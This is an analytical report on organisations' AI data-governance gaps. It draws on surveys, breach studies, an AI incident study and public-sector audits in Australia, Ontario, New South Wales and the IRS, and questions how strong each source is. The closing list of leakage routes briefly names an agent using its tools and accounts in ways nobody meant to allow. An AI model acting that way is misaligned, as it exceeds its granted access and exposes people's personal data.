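The rule was late, as the view would predict. The city council passed it in 2021, but the city did not start enforcing it until July 2023, after writing detailed regulations and postponing the date twice.

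For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked how 391 employers had responded. They found published audits from 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

These counts can't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and the city's regulations define this narrowly. An employer whose recruiters give more weight to an interview than to the software's score can conclude that it has no duty to publish anything. Outsiders can't distinguish such an employer from one that ignores the law, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". The good audit results may also be misleading, because an employer with a bad audit has a strong reason to stop using the tool or decide that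 the law does not apply.

A later audit suggests that enforcement was weak too. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) reported that the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two about these tools in about two years, perhaps because rejected applicants seldom know that software assessed them.

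Legislators caused part of this failure by letting employers judge for themselves whether the law applied. But if uncertainty about how to comply had been the main obstacle, employers given a set formula should have produced many more than 18 audits. At least in New York, a clear method had little effect without a clear scope and someone to check compliance.

### The case against blaming the law

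The opposing view is that most of the relevant law was already in force. The 2026 regulation did not change that, and the amended AI Act states that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under the act. The electricity company's customer service assistant is probably not high-risk, so Article 10 will not cover it in 2027 or later. The company's duty to control who reads the complaints comes from the GDPR, which has not been postponed.

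Even for high-risk systems, companies should find some of Article 10 familiar. A company that kept good records under the GDPR would already know where its personal data came from and why it collected the data. Hodge (2026), in *Experts warn of ‘compliance conflict’ between GDPR and companies’ AI use*, suggests that companies spent a decade working out why they collect and keep personal data, and that their rapid adoption of AI may now put that work at risk. On this account, the conflict comes from how companies use AI, not from contradictory laws.

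Critics also argue that postponement rewards companies for doing nothing. Suppose two companies each need to spend €200,000 to comply with Article 10. One spends it in time for August 2026, and the other waits until December 2027. At an interest rate of 8%, the second company saves about €21,000 over those 16 months, and it may be able to use standards that did not exist when the first did the work. If both expect another postponement, neither has much reason to start early on the next deadline.

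The AI Act's grace period adds to this advantage. A provider that puts a credit model on the market on 1 December 2027 can keep selling it without complying with the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design, while a competitor that launches the next day must comply at once. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The original act had a similar exemption, but the European Union has now given companies 16 more months to qualify for it.

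Digital rights groups make a related objection to the proposed changes to the GDPR. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* argues that a special rule on legitimate interest could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. If so, companies that trained on personal data while the law was in dispute would benefit most, and those that left the data out would have put themselves at a disadvantage unnecessarily. Supporters of the reform reply that companies can't obey a rule nobody can interpret. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting the legitimate interest provision.

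Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that companies consider the reforms too slow, while digital rights groups think they go too far. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, accepts that Europe's rules have become too complex, but argues that businesses invest where rules are clear and enforcement is predictable. That is a reason to simplify the rules once and then leave them alone, because repeated changes can discourage companies from preparing even when each change makes the rules lighter.

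## How large the gap is, according to surveys and incident records

All four explanations depend on there being a gap. The figures quoted as proof range from about two-thirds of organisations to 99.6% of AI incidents, but they measure different things in different groups, and the most alarming one is the weakest evidence. The best evidence comes from a random sample of British businesses.

### A random sample of British businesses

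The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commission a yearly cyber security survey. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research firm Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. Ipsos chose them at random and weighted the businesses' answers to match the national mix of sizes, sectors and regions. The survey leaves out sole traders, most public bodies, and businesses with no IT or online presence.

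The questions on AI were new. Among businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Ipsos asked these three groups whether they had security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI. Only 24% did, while 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months and 31% had no plans. Charities gave similar answers.

The 24% figure may slightly understate how many businesses using AI had security practices for it, because some of those who answered had not started using AI and had nothing to protect yet. Businesses with security practices for AI make up 0.31 × 0.24, or 7.4%, of all businesses. Even if every one of them was already using AI, they would be only 7.4 / 21, or about 35%, of the businesses that were. DSIT puts the margin of error for the full business sample at 2.6 percentage points or less, and it is probably about four points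 for the smaller group that answered this question. If sampling error meant the true figure was 28% rather than 24%, the share would be at most 41%. So roughly six in ten of the businesses using AI, and probably more, had no security practices for it.

Larger businesses were more likely to use AI, with 39% of medium-sized businesses and 45% of large ones having adopted it. DSIT does not split the 24% by size, and that average mostly describes very small firms, because about 81% of British businesses, not counting sole traders, have fewer than ten employees. On an older question, 31% of these micro businesses had a formal cyber security policy, compared with 89% of large businesses. A large electricity company is therefore probably much more likely than the average business to have practices for AI.

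The question also covers only security, which is one part of data governance. The electricity company could truthfully answer yes because it had tested whether outsiders could break into its assistant, even though its marketing staff could read complaints through the same assistant. A garage with four employees might answer no, although the owner has told everyone to keep customers' details out of chatbots. DSIT acknowledges that organisations may give answers that flatter them, in which case the true position would be worse than the reported one.

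### Organisations that have already suffered a breach

People quote IBM's annual study of data breaches far more often. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out the interviews, and IBM sponsors the study and analyses the results. IBM (2026) covers 602 organisations around the world that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million per breach.

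The table compares the results with those in IBM and Ponemon's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). Several of the newer figures come from ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a trade publication's detailed account of the full 2026 report.

| Share of breached organisations | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI governance policy | 41% | 35% |
| Policy still in development | 22% | 33% |
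| Policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Security incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Lacked proper access controls, among those with such an incident | 97% | 92% |
| Security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |

The share of organisations without a policy rose from 63% to 68% in 2026, but this is poor evidence that governance got worse. News reports usually get these figures by adding the first two rows together, which hides the fact that fewer organisations had nothing at all and more had a draft. Ponemon also recruits different organisations each year and does not choose them at random, so nobody can calculate a proper margin of error. Even with two random samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a five-point difference.

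Of the organisations surveyed earlier, 37% had a policy and 22% were writing one. If organisations usually finished a draft within a year, about 59% of a similar group should have had a policy by 2026, but 32% did. The organisations were different, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with many drafts taking longer than a year or never becoming policy.

The 2025 report is also inconsistent. It gives 63% as the share of organisations without AI governance policies, and a few pages later 87% as the share with no policies or processes to reduce AI risk, without explaining the difference. Some of its percentages cover only part of the sample. For example, IBM (2025) reported that 34% of organisations with a policy regularly audited for unapproved AI. If organisations without a policy ran no such audits, the share of the whole sample was about 13%.

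Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the study can't show whether a policy makes a breach less likely. If 68% of organisations that had no breach also lacked a policy, having one would appear to make no difference. The figures also don't describe organisations in general. Ponemon believes its sample leans towards organisations with more mature privacy and security programmes, so others may be even less likely to have a policy, but it did not test how those that declined to take part differed.

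### Missing access controls and the cost of shadow AI

The figures on access controls look like stronger evidence that governance prevents harm. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of the organisations used access controls on AI models and data. Among the 21% with an AI-related breach, only 8% had proper access controls. If both questions measured the same thing, about 4% of the organisations with controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 32% of those without.

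That is an eightfold difference, but the questions probably did not measure the same thing. An organisation whose AI has just leaked data is likely to conclude that it lacked proper controls, even if it thought otherwise before the leak. Organisations with good access controls also tend to do other things well, such as updating their software. Access controls very probably help, since they are designed to stop people from reading data, but the size of the effect can't be determined from the study. IBM also sells products that control access to data and advertises them on the same page.

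Similarly, unapproved AI, or shadow AI, may not account for all of the extra cost of the breaches that involve it. Those breaches cost an average of $5.39 million in 2026, while the average for all breaches was $4.99 million. The breaches without shadow AI must therefore have cost about $4.7 million on average, or about $700,000 less than those with it.

The size of the organisation could produce the same difference. Suppose that half the organisations are large and lose $6 million in a breach, while the other half are smaller and lose $4 million, whether or not shadow AI is involved. If shadow AI is involved in 60% of the large organisations' breaches and 26% of the smaller ones', it would appear in 43% of all breaches. Those breaches would cost an average of $5.4 million and the rest $4.7 million, which matches the pattern IBM found, even though shadow AI adds nothing to the cost of a breach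 in this example. IBM compares costs for one factor at a time, so its averages can't show whether size explains the difference.

The share of organisations reporting shadow AI incidents rose from 20% to 43%, an increase too large to dismiss as chance differences in which organisations were sampled. Part of it may reflect greater awareness, since in 2025 another 11% of organisations did not know whether they had had such an incident.

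Evidence from outside the breached group suggests that unapproved use is widespread. *AI is Ready but Firms are Not* (2026), a Thomson Reuters report based on a survey of 1,800 professionals, found that one third of lawyers, accountants and compliance staff used AI tools their employers had not approved. Thomson Reuters sells approved tools to these professions, so it has an interest in the result. But if the figure is roughly right and people decide independently, a team of ten has a 98% chance of including at least one such user. Almost every sizeable firm would then have some shadow AI, and it would be more useful to know which data people put into it, since some uses, such as rewording a lunch invitation, do little harm.

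### What companies publish about their policies

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, examined disclosures by 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. It used public documents and, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, companies' answers to a survey. It found that 43.7% of the companies publicly described an AI strategy. Of these, 76% showed no evidence of a policy for checking the quality of the data used to train AI.

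This study has a large international sample and deals directly with data. However, a company can have a policy without publishing it. Among companies with a strategy, the true share with such a policy would be 24% if every company that had one disclosed it, 48% if only half did, and 96% if only a quarter did. The study does not show which of these is closest.

Companies have ordinary reasons for saying nothing. Most internal policies stay internal, and the GDPR does not require a company to publish its impact assessments. A retailer that only buys finished AI products may have no training data to check. On the other hand, a published policy doesn't prove that anyone follows it, so the 24% may overstate actual practice.

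The distinction is easily lost when others repeat the findings. The foundation and UNESCO found that 72% of companies did not report any impact assessment of their AI. In an article about the study, the information company Thomson Reuters stated that these companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", which the study did not establish. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* stated more carefully that fewer than one in five companies reported a privacy or data protection assessment specific to AI.

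Disclosure can also change much faster than practice. Thomson Reuters reports that the share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, that disclosed information about AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Their internal controls are very unlikely to have improved sixfold in that time. If the 76% falls next year, companies may be checking their data more carefully, or they may only have started to write about it.

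Still, customers and other outsiders can't hold a company to a policy they can't find, even if a good one exists on its internal website.

### The study of 480 AI incidents

Records of actual failures may be more objective than surveys, which can depend too much on what organisations choose to disclose. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) starts with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms. The researchers removed scams, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance, which left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then used automated analysis, mostly keyword searches, to look for evidence that organisations had followed the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk.

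The most striking result, that 99.6% of the incidents showed no evidence of an impact assessment, is based on published reports about each incident and the database's own notes. A journalist writing about a hospital chatbot that revealed patients' details will rarely mention whether the hospital had completed an impact assessment, so a hospital that had written an excellent one could still count towards the 99.6%.

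The calculation of the 99.6% figure is also doubtful. Mumtaz and colleagues considered the GDPR applicable to only 219 incidents, but no whole number out of 219 rounds to 99.6%. 478 out of 480 does, so the figure apparently includes 261 incidents in which the GDPR did not require an assessment. The paper's list of coded rules also omits the article on impact assessments, so readers can't tell which words counted as evidence of an assessment.

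A much more informative result from the same study is that Mumtaz and colleagues could not find enough evidence to judge GDPR compliance in 92.2% of the 219 incidents. They classified about nine incidents as non-compliant and eight as compliant. This shows how rarely outsiders can check what an organisation did before its AI failed, but it provides almost no evidence of how often organisations did the data governance work.

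In the same study, 77.1% of incidents lacked evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems already in use. Those rules had not begun to apply by mid-2026, so the organisations involved were not yet legally required to follow them.

Of the incidents Mumtaz and colleagues studied, organisations discovered 24 through their own monitoring, and outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators discovered the other 456. They rated 87.5% of the incidents that organisations discovered as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, but only 5.3% of those that outsiders discovered. They base their main recommendation on this difference.

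This comparison is partly circular because the study used how an incident came to light as one of its indicators of monitoring. It is like counting a smoke alarm as evidence of fire safety and then finding that houses where an alarm detected the fire had better fire safety. The gap was smaller under the American framework, at 95.8% against 58.1%. That comparison is less circular because the framework also covers actions such as withdrawing a faulty system, but monitoring is still part of the score.

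Mumtaz and colleagues warn that organisations that catch their own failures may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses many incidents that organisations resolve privately. The second point also weakens their finding that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents, because incidents that outsiders know about are more likely to be in the database. These 24 cases add little to the argument for internal monitoring, although it is a sensible recommendation.

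### The case that the gap is overstated

A sceptic could doubt that the gap in the British survey is specific to AI. Only 30% of British businesses had carried out any cyber security risk assessment in the past year, 19% had trained staff in cyber security, and 15% had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. The 24% with practices for AI looks ordinary by comparison. Small firms neglect most formal security work, and AI may just be the newest area they neglect.

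Most surveys also count AI-specific documents or measures, although an organisation's general data rules may already cover AI. For example, 73% of British businesses restricted administrator and access rights to specific users, which can protect data from software as well as people. The 45% of businesses that considered AI irrelevant to their organisation may have had little to govern.

Most breaches seem to cost businesses little. DSIT found that the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and the most expensive 5% of cases started at £4,000. IBM's average of nearly $5 million comes from a very different group of breaches. For the 2025 edition of IBM's report, Ponemon examined only breaches that exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records, while DSIT's British survey includes phishing emails that did no damage.

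The first point holds for much of the gap. A business with no security policy at all has a problem that isn't specific to AI, and it probably needs basic data governance before an AI register. But the fact that the gap predates AI doesn't make it smaller, and an AI assistant can make old weaknesses in file permissions more serious.

The argument that general data rules cover AI by default holds only for organisations that have such rules. DSIT found that only 51% of businesses had one of the most basic kinds, rules for storing and moving personal data securely. Some of the businesses without them hold very little personal data, but nothing in the survey suggests that all of them do.

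The costs are low, but they include only what businesses believe they themselves incurred, not any harm to their customers. The British figures are good evidence that the typical firm has little financial reason to hurry, which supports the view that organisations postpone their duties, but they are weak evidence that postponement does no harm.

### The range the figures allow

The table sets out how far each source can take a reader who wants a number.

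| Question | Reported figure | Range it allows |
|---|---|---|
| How many British businesses that use AI have security practices for it? | 24% of those using, adopting or considering AI (DSIT) | At most about 35%, or 41% with sampling error |
| How many organisations have a finished AI policy? | 32% of breached organisations (ComplexDiscovery) | None that anyone can calculate for other organisations |
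| How many companies with an AI strategy have a policy on the quality of training data? | 24% show evidence of one (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO) | From 24% to nearly all |
| How often did an impact assessment precede an AI incident? | 0.4% of incidents show evidence of one (Mumtaz and colleagues) | Almost anything |

The sources suggest that in late 2025 most British businesses using AI had no specific practices for securing it, and that most of the breached organisations in IBM's study had no finished policy. They don't show that almost every organisation skips its impact assessments, or that governance deteriorated between 2025 and 2026. Estimates for large companies, which hold the most data, vary very widely. None of these studies measures the governance gap directly, which requires inspecting organisations from the inside, as public auditors have done.

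If every business in the British survey that planned to introduce security practices within 12 months did so, the share with them would rise from 24% to about 62% by the end of 2026. Firms that have only just adopted AI would lower that figure slightly. If DSIT repeats the question and the share is still close to a quarter, most of those plans were probably never serious.

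## What auditors found inside public bodies

Public auditors can check an organisation's answers against its own records. In September 2024 the Australian Taxation Office told the Australian National Audit Office that it had listed all its uses of AI, which is the answer a survey would have recorded. A month later the tax office told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, in work that began in 2016. In January 2025 it added that it was using commercial software with AI built in.

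### How the auditors worked

For its February 2025 report, the ANAO read the tax office's emails and files, met its staff, and went through its systems with them. It looked most closely at 14 AI models the office had put into use between July 2023 and May 2024.

Other auditors used different records. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) relies partly on the Canadian province's network monitoring and on AI vendors' bids. The Audit Office of New South Wales examined ten agencies in that Australian state for *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax service. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, checked the IRS's list of AI systems for errors and missing tools.

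The broadest of these audits is probably the weakest evidence, because it is closer to a survey than the others are. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), led by Israel's audit office, compares 12 countries. National audit offices worked through more than 92 questions about their own governments, and some could not answer all of them.

All these audits cover public bodies, which have no competitors and usually have to keep more records than private companies. The auditors chose several of these bodies because they use a lot of AI, so the results don't describe an average agency. Audits are also slow, and the Australian count of models, Ontario's web records and the American list were each about nine months old when the auditors published them.

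Auditors also mostly examine documents. If they find no legal assessment of a model, it may be that nobody considered the law, or that somebody did but kept no record. Australia's Auditor-General acknowledges that the ANAO is still building the skills to test how AI tools operate in practice. An audit based on documents could easily miss that a model had memorised taxpayers' details.

### Incomplete lists of AI systems

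The tax office's list of its 43 AI models included each model's name, its group and when it ran, but not its purpose, the data it used or the results of any privacy assessment. Anyone who wanted to know which models used a particular set of records would have had to ask each team. In its planning documents, the tax office described gathering such information by hand as costly and slow.

The IRS had a more detailed list, but it added some uses of AI late and left others out. The list grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Part of that growth came from late entries, because 43 of the uses had started before August 2022 but were not listed until 2023 or later. Work on a system that looks for possible insider threats began in November 2022, and the IRS listed it 31 months later. GAO also found that the list omitted several AI tools that officials said they had contracted for to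 help build criminal cases.

Changing rules caused some of the delay. Federal guidance required agencies to list all regression models, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. IRS officials told GAO that explaining the requirements to staff also took time.

In New South Wales, all ten agencies had an AI register, but only six recorded every use of AI. The other four recorded only systems they had assessed under the state's framework for AI risks. This is a serious flaw, because part of a register's purpose is to help managers find systems that nobody has assessed. The Audit Office of New South Wales also points out that suppliers are adding AI to software and cloud services that agencies already use. A new AI feature can therefore arrive without a new project or purchase to prompt an assessment.

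### Assessments that nobody completed

Of the Australian tax office's 43 models, 32 (74%) did not have a completed data ethics assessment. This assessment covers, among other things, whether a use of data is lawful, necessary and fair. The office had made it compulsory in January 2022, but only for new or significantly changed uses of data, so some of the 32 models may not have needed one.

The office had introduced 22 of the models since the rule began, and 12 of those had no assessment. It judged that only two of the 21 older models had changed significantly, and neither had an assessment. By its reading of the rule, 24 models therefore needed an assessment and 14 of them (58%) lacked one. The ANAO thought this reading was too narrow, because the office's own guidance counted updates to a model's data as significant changes. If every older model had changed significantly by that standard,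 the rate would be 74%. The true rate of non-compliance is therefore between 58% and 74%.

The assessments might not have taken long to complete, since two documents covered all 11 assessed models. One assessment can cover a family of similar models.

The tax office was slow to assess the models it uses to check claims for work expenses. It began using the first of them in August 2021 and completed a properly approved privacy check about 11 months later. It concluded that it did not need a full privacy impact assessment because the project used existing processes. In December 2023 and February 2024, the data ethics team asked the data science team for progress on a related assessment and got no reply. The office completed the data ethics assessment in December 2024, during the audit.

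The assessment form was part of the problem because it didn't suit AI. The tax office recognised this in August 2021. It started testing an additional form in April 2022, ended the trial in August 2023 and issued the revised version in August 2024. ChatGPT was released during those three years. But staff could have completed the old form in the meantime, as the rule required, and added the missing questions later.

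Other neglected duties had little to do with AI. The tax office had approved the computing platform for its models on condition that staff check whether certain security controls worked. The platform has run in the cloud since December 2022, but by June 2024 staff had not finished the checks or planned the remaining ones. For two years, nobody at the office reviewed the cloud provider's reports on its own security.

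The ANAO also found evidence of symbolic compliance. Before the 14 recent models went into use, officials signed checklists stating that colleagues had "reviewed and accepted" all 33 of their design documents. The auditors found no evidence that 15 of those documents had been approved.

Agencies in New South Wales did better on assessments. Auditors selected 15 AI projects and found that agencies had applied the state's framework to 13. The other two had started before the framework existed, although under current guidance, agencies should assess existing systems too. Four projects had no cyber security risk assessment. These results aren't directly comparable with the Australian tax office's, because the frameworks differ and the auditors looked at a selection of projects rather than every model.

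One of those agencies, Transport for NSW, shows that governance can come before deployment. In July 2024 it began using AI to detect drivers and passengers without seatbelts. It had identified the necessary legal changes early enough for parliament to pass them in 2023, and had developed privacy controls with the state's Privacy Commissioner. The system deletes images that show no offence, and nobody sees most images. At least three people review a possible offence before a driver receives a fine.

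Transport for NSW already ran similar cameras to detect mobile phone use, so it knew the legal problems. It also had an unusually strong reason to prepare, because drivers can challenge their fines in court, whereas a taxpayer may never know that a model selected their claim for checking.

### Committees, owners and their limits

The ANAO found that the Australian tax office had not clearly defined who was responsible for AI across the organisation or for individual models. One committee's stated job was to fulfil the AI strategy, but the office told auditors that the committee had no formal role in the strategy. A panel for difficult data ethics questions had existed since November 2021 but had not met by April 2024. The executive committee discussed AI five times in two years, but there was no agreement on what staff should report to it.

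When the requests about work expenses went unanswered, a single senior official had authority over the rule, the team that promoted it and the team that ignored it. This suggests that the failure was not the problem of many hands that it appears to be. The data ethics team and the data science team both belonged to a part of the tax office called Smarter Data. The deputy commissioner in charge of Smarter Data also owned the data ethics framework and was personally accountable for the risk that the office would misuse data. In November 2024, the office made that official accountable for AI as a whole, which was sensible but added little to the official's existing power over the two teams.

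At the IRS, by contrast, each use of AI had an owner in a business unit. Several bodies oversaw individual uses, but GAO found that none of them managed AI investments across the agency. A central team created in 2024 helped owners follow the rules and maintained the list of systems. In 2025 it lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors, which left too few people to do much beyond asking other units to fill in forms.

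The New South Wales results show what agencies tend to do first. The table shows how many of ten agencies had considered AI in each part of their governance.

| Part of governance | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Accountability for AI | 10 |
| Training in responsible use | 8 |
| Risk management | 5 |
| IT policies and testing | 4 |
| Procurement and contracts | 1 |

All ten agencies had considered who should be accountable for AI, but only half had reviewed how they manage risk. Naming an owner takes one meeting, while new testing procedures and contracts take months of work. The figures may overstate the agencies' progress, because they count any agency that had considered a subject.

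According to EUROSAI, all 12 countries studied had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. All 12 reported a shortage of AI experts. An oversight body without guidelines or enough experts can't easily tell an agency what to change.

### Unapproved AI in Ontario

Ontario's government had approved one generative AI website for its staff, Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Between April and August 2025, 94% of staff's use of popular generative AI sites was on unapproved ones.

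About 12,000 of the government's 55,000 staff visited roughly 400 AI websites in those months. Microsoft's Defender security software gave 244 of the sites a score of five or less out of ten, and the Auditor General of Ontario treated these as unsafe or unsecured. A site that one person opened once counts as much toward the 244 as one that thousands used every day. Microsoft also makes the approved tool, so it is not a neutral judge of competing sites, though its scores may still be accurate.

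The ministry responsible could see which sites staff visited and how much data they sent, but not what the data contained. It therefore could not have known if someone had uploaded personal information, as a child-protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria did with ChatGPT, and the audit doesn't show whether any of these staff did. Even Copilot Chat was not always safe. Its data protection came on automatically in the standard browser, but staff could bypass it by using Chrome or Firefox without logging in to their work account.

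Ontario had offered a good course on responsible use of AI since January 2024 but had not made it compulsory. By August 2025, 1,800 people, or 3% of staff, had completed it. Even if all of them were among the 12,000 who visited AI websites, 85% of those visitors had not taken the course.

The ministry already had the monitoring data and could block sites. Canada's federal government and British Columbia blocked one worrying AI website in February 2025. Ontario warned its staff about the site that month and blocked it in March. Yet the ministry had set no target for the use of Copilot Chat and had not investigated why so few people chose it. Perhaps the other tools were better, in which case a ban alone would encourage staff to use them on their own phones.

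The Australian tax office had far less information about this problem. More than 2,000 of its staff were using approved generative AI tools, and by December 2024 it knew of six breaches of its policy, each reported by the person who committed it. Ontario's records suggest that a count based on self-reporting could badly understate unapproved use.

### Vendors approved without security documents

Ontario also chose 20 vendors of AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and write the notes. The scribes handle some of the most sensitive data people share. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, ran the competition, and healthcare providers can now buy from the approved list.

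Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no outside audit report or certificate of their security. Five submitted neither a threat assessment nor a privacy impact assessment. The rules allowed vendors to give a date for supplying such documents instead, and every vendor declared that it had them. Some probably did have the documents, but Supply Ontario approved the vendors without seeing the evidence. It also relied on the vendors' word that they stored data in Canada.

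The scoring made these documents almost irrelevant. A vendor needed 371 points out of 530, with no minimum in any category. Supply Ontario gave up to 159 points for a vendor's presence in Ontario, but only 10 for threat and privacy assessments and 20 for the main outside security report. A vendor could score zero on all its security criteria, which were worth 93 points, on the accuracy of its notes (20 points) and on controls against bias (10 points). It could still reach:

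530 − 93 − 20 − 10 = 407 points

That is 36 more than it needed, so a local office could compensate for having no proof of security. This makes little sense if the purpose is to protect patients.

Accuracy was also a problem. Evaluators gave every vendor the same two simulated appointments. Nine of the approved systems invented information, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.

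Weak bargaining power is a poor explanation, because Supply Ontario was buying for a whole province and wrote the rules of the competition itself. According to its response to the audit, all its current AI scribe contracts now require an annual outside security report. If the vendors agreed to that after winning, they would very likely have agreed to it before.

### What has changed since the audits

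During the ANAO's audit, the Australian tax office created an AI governance team and a new committee for data and analytics, and revised its ethics assessment. The ANAO doesn't know whether the audit prompted these changes, and did not check how well they worked. In its response (ATO, 2025), the tax office agreed to all seven recommendations, which included completing the missing ethics assessments.

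The tax office had planned to finish an AI policy in 2024 but postponed it to December 2025. The policy now exists, and Watson (2026), the office's chief data officer, describes its main rules in *Speech to Australian Government Data Summit*. Staff may use only approved tools for approved purposes, a person must oversee the AI, and people rather than systems are accountable for the results. The office has also chosen seven priority uses for AI, partly to stop separate experiments from multiplying.

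Watson did not say whether staff had completed the missing assessments, so the audit's most important question is still open. Some other remedies are also slow. The office planned to fully monitor its models by December 2026. It rated its risk of misusing data as above the level it would accept, and expected to reduce the risk to that level by the end of a strategy planned for 2029.

Ontario's ministry reports that it has blocked high-risk AI websites and that about 23,000 staff, around 42% of the workforce, now use Copilot Chat each month. That figure doesn't measure how much staff still use other tools. The auditors have not checked these claims and will return to them in a follow-up report after two years. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores for security, accuracy and bias in future competitions, but refused to give those criteria more weight.

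In New South Wales, auditors recommended in 2025 that agencies create a central list of AI systems, adopt an AI policy and consider AI in their governance. By 2026 all ten agencies in the new audit had a list, though four of the lists were incomplete. Despite the recommendation, only five agencies had their own AI policy, and five had not fully built AI risks into their governance. The 2026 report doesn't compare these counts with figures for the same ten agencies a year earlier, so it doesn't show how much progress they made. The state issued a new policy for all agencies in July 2026, too late for the audit to test.

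The ANAO asked Australian federal bodies about AI in two successive years. Among those using AI, the share with an internal policy on it rose from 44% in 2022–23 to 64% in 2023–24. The number using AI without a policy still grew, from about 15 to 20, because the total using AI more than doubled, from 27 to 56.

*Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (November 2024), from TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, called on the tax service to speed up its work on AI governance. Within a few months, staff cuts had removed most of the governance team. In August 2025 the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, told its IT organisations to start using approved AI tools immediately. The IRS issued a new governance policy in February 2026 and agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, but it was under a hiring freeze.

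### Which explanations the findings support

The table assigns each main finding to the explanations that fit it best.

| Finding | Auditor | Explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most models at the Australian tax office had no ethics assessment | ANAO | Postponed duties, and partly policies that don't fit | The rule had applied since January 2022, but the form did not suit AI until August 2024 |
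| Staff left security checks unfinished | ANAO | Postponed duties | The office had made the checks a condition of its own approval |
| Roles were unclear, and one panel never met | ANAO | Divided responsibility | Several committees dealt with AI without a clear division of work |
| 94% of generative AI use was outside the approved tool | Auditor General of Ontario | Postponed duties | The ministry had the data and could block sites |
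| Vendors won approval without security documents | Auditor General of Ontario | Postponed duties | The buyer wrote the rules and could have insisted |
| Four of ten registers were incomplete | Audit Office of New South Wales | Policies that don't fit | Agencies listed only assessed systems, while AI also arrives in existing software |
| Half of the agencies had not fully built AI risks into governance | Audit Office of New South Wales | Policies that don't fit, and postponed duties | Older risk rules did not cover AI, but auditors had recommended the change in 2025 |
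| The IRS listed many systems late or not at all | GAO | Changing law, and divided responsibility | Definitions changed, and many separate units had to report |
| The IRS governance team lost most of its staff | GAO | None fits well | The team knew its duties but no longer had enough people |
| About half of 12 countries had no published guidelines | EUROSAI | Late law | Agencies had a supervisor but few official instructions |

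The audits support the postponement view most strongly. The Australian tax office knew its duty because it had written the rule itself, and it showed it could comply by completing the assessment for its work expenses models once auditors were examining them. Ontario could block websites and demand documents, and did both after its audit.

The evidence that these bodies gained by waiting is weaker. None of them makes a profit, but they have reasons to put new systems first. Ontario's government wanted to be the "most AI-enabled government in Canada", and the US Treasury ordered its staff to adopt AI at once. The Australian tax office told auditors that "prioritisation and resource constraints" had slowed its work on data governance, which probably meant both a real shortage of people and a decision to use them elsewhere. The IRS also had a real shortage, which the people left to govern AI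 had not chosen.

The way auditors work also favours this explanation. They compare what an organisation does with what its rules require, so they find ignored rules more easily than they notice rules nobody has thought of, such as a limit on what an agent may infer. The Australian tax office's own review concluded in April 2024 that AI needed more distinct governance than its other uses of data. The view that old policies don't fit is therefore probably stronger than the table suggests, especially for systems newer than those these auditors examined.

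Divided responsibility explains some of the confusion at the tax offices, but less than one might expect from the number of committees. All ten agencies in New South Wales had considered accountability for AI, but half still hadn't fully dealt with its risks.

The audits support the legal explanation least. Changing federal definitions did disrupt the IRS's list, and the IRS had to issue three versions of its AI policy between May 2024 and February 2026. But most of the rules these public bodies neglected were their own or had been in force for years, and no law prevented Supply Ontario from asking to see a security report. EUROSAI also says the EU's AI Act strongly encourages preparation, although governments expect it to be demanding.

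## How personal and confidential data have been exposed

Personal or confidential data is exposed when someone who should not have it obtains it, or easily could. Auditors can show that a rule is missing or that nobody completed an assessment, but their reports rarely show whether data then reached the wrong people. Accounts of individual exposures do show this, and the better ones also identify the control that failed.

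Data can escape through AI systems by four main routes:

- Employees enter it into an outside tool that their employer doesn't control.
- An assistant inside the organisation uses or reveals material that it should have left out.
- Outsiders break into the systems of an AI vendor, or use the vendor's product to reach its customers' data.
- An agent uses its tools and accounts in ways that nobody meant to allow.

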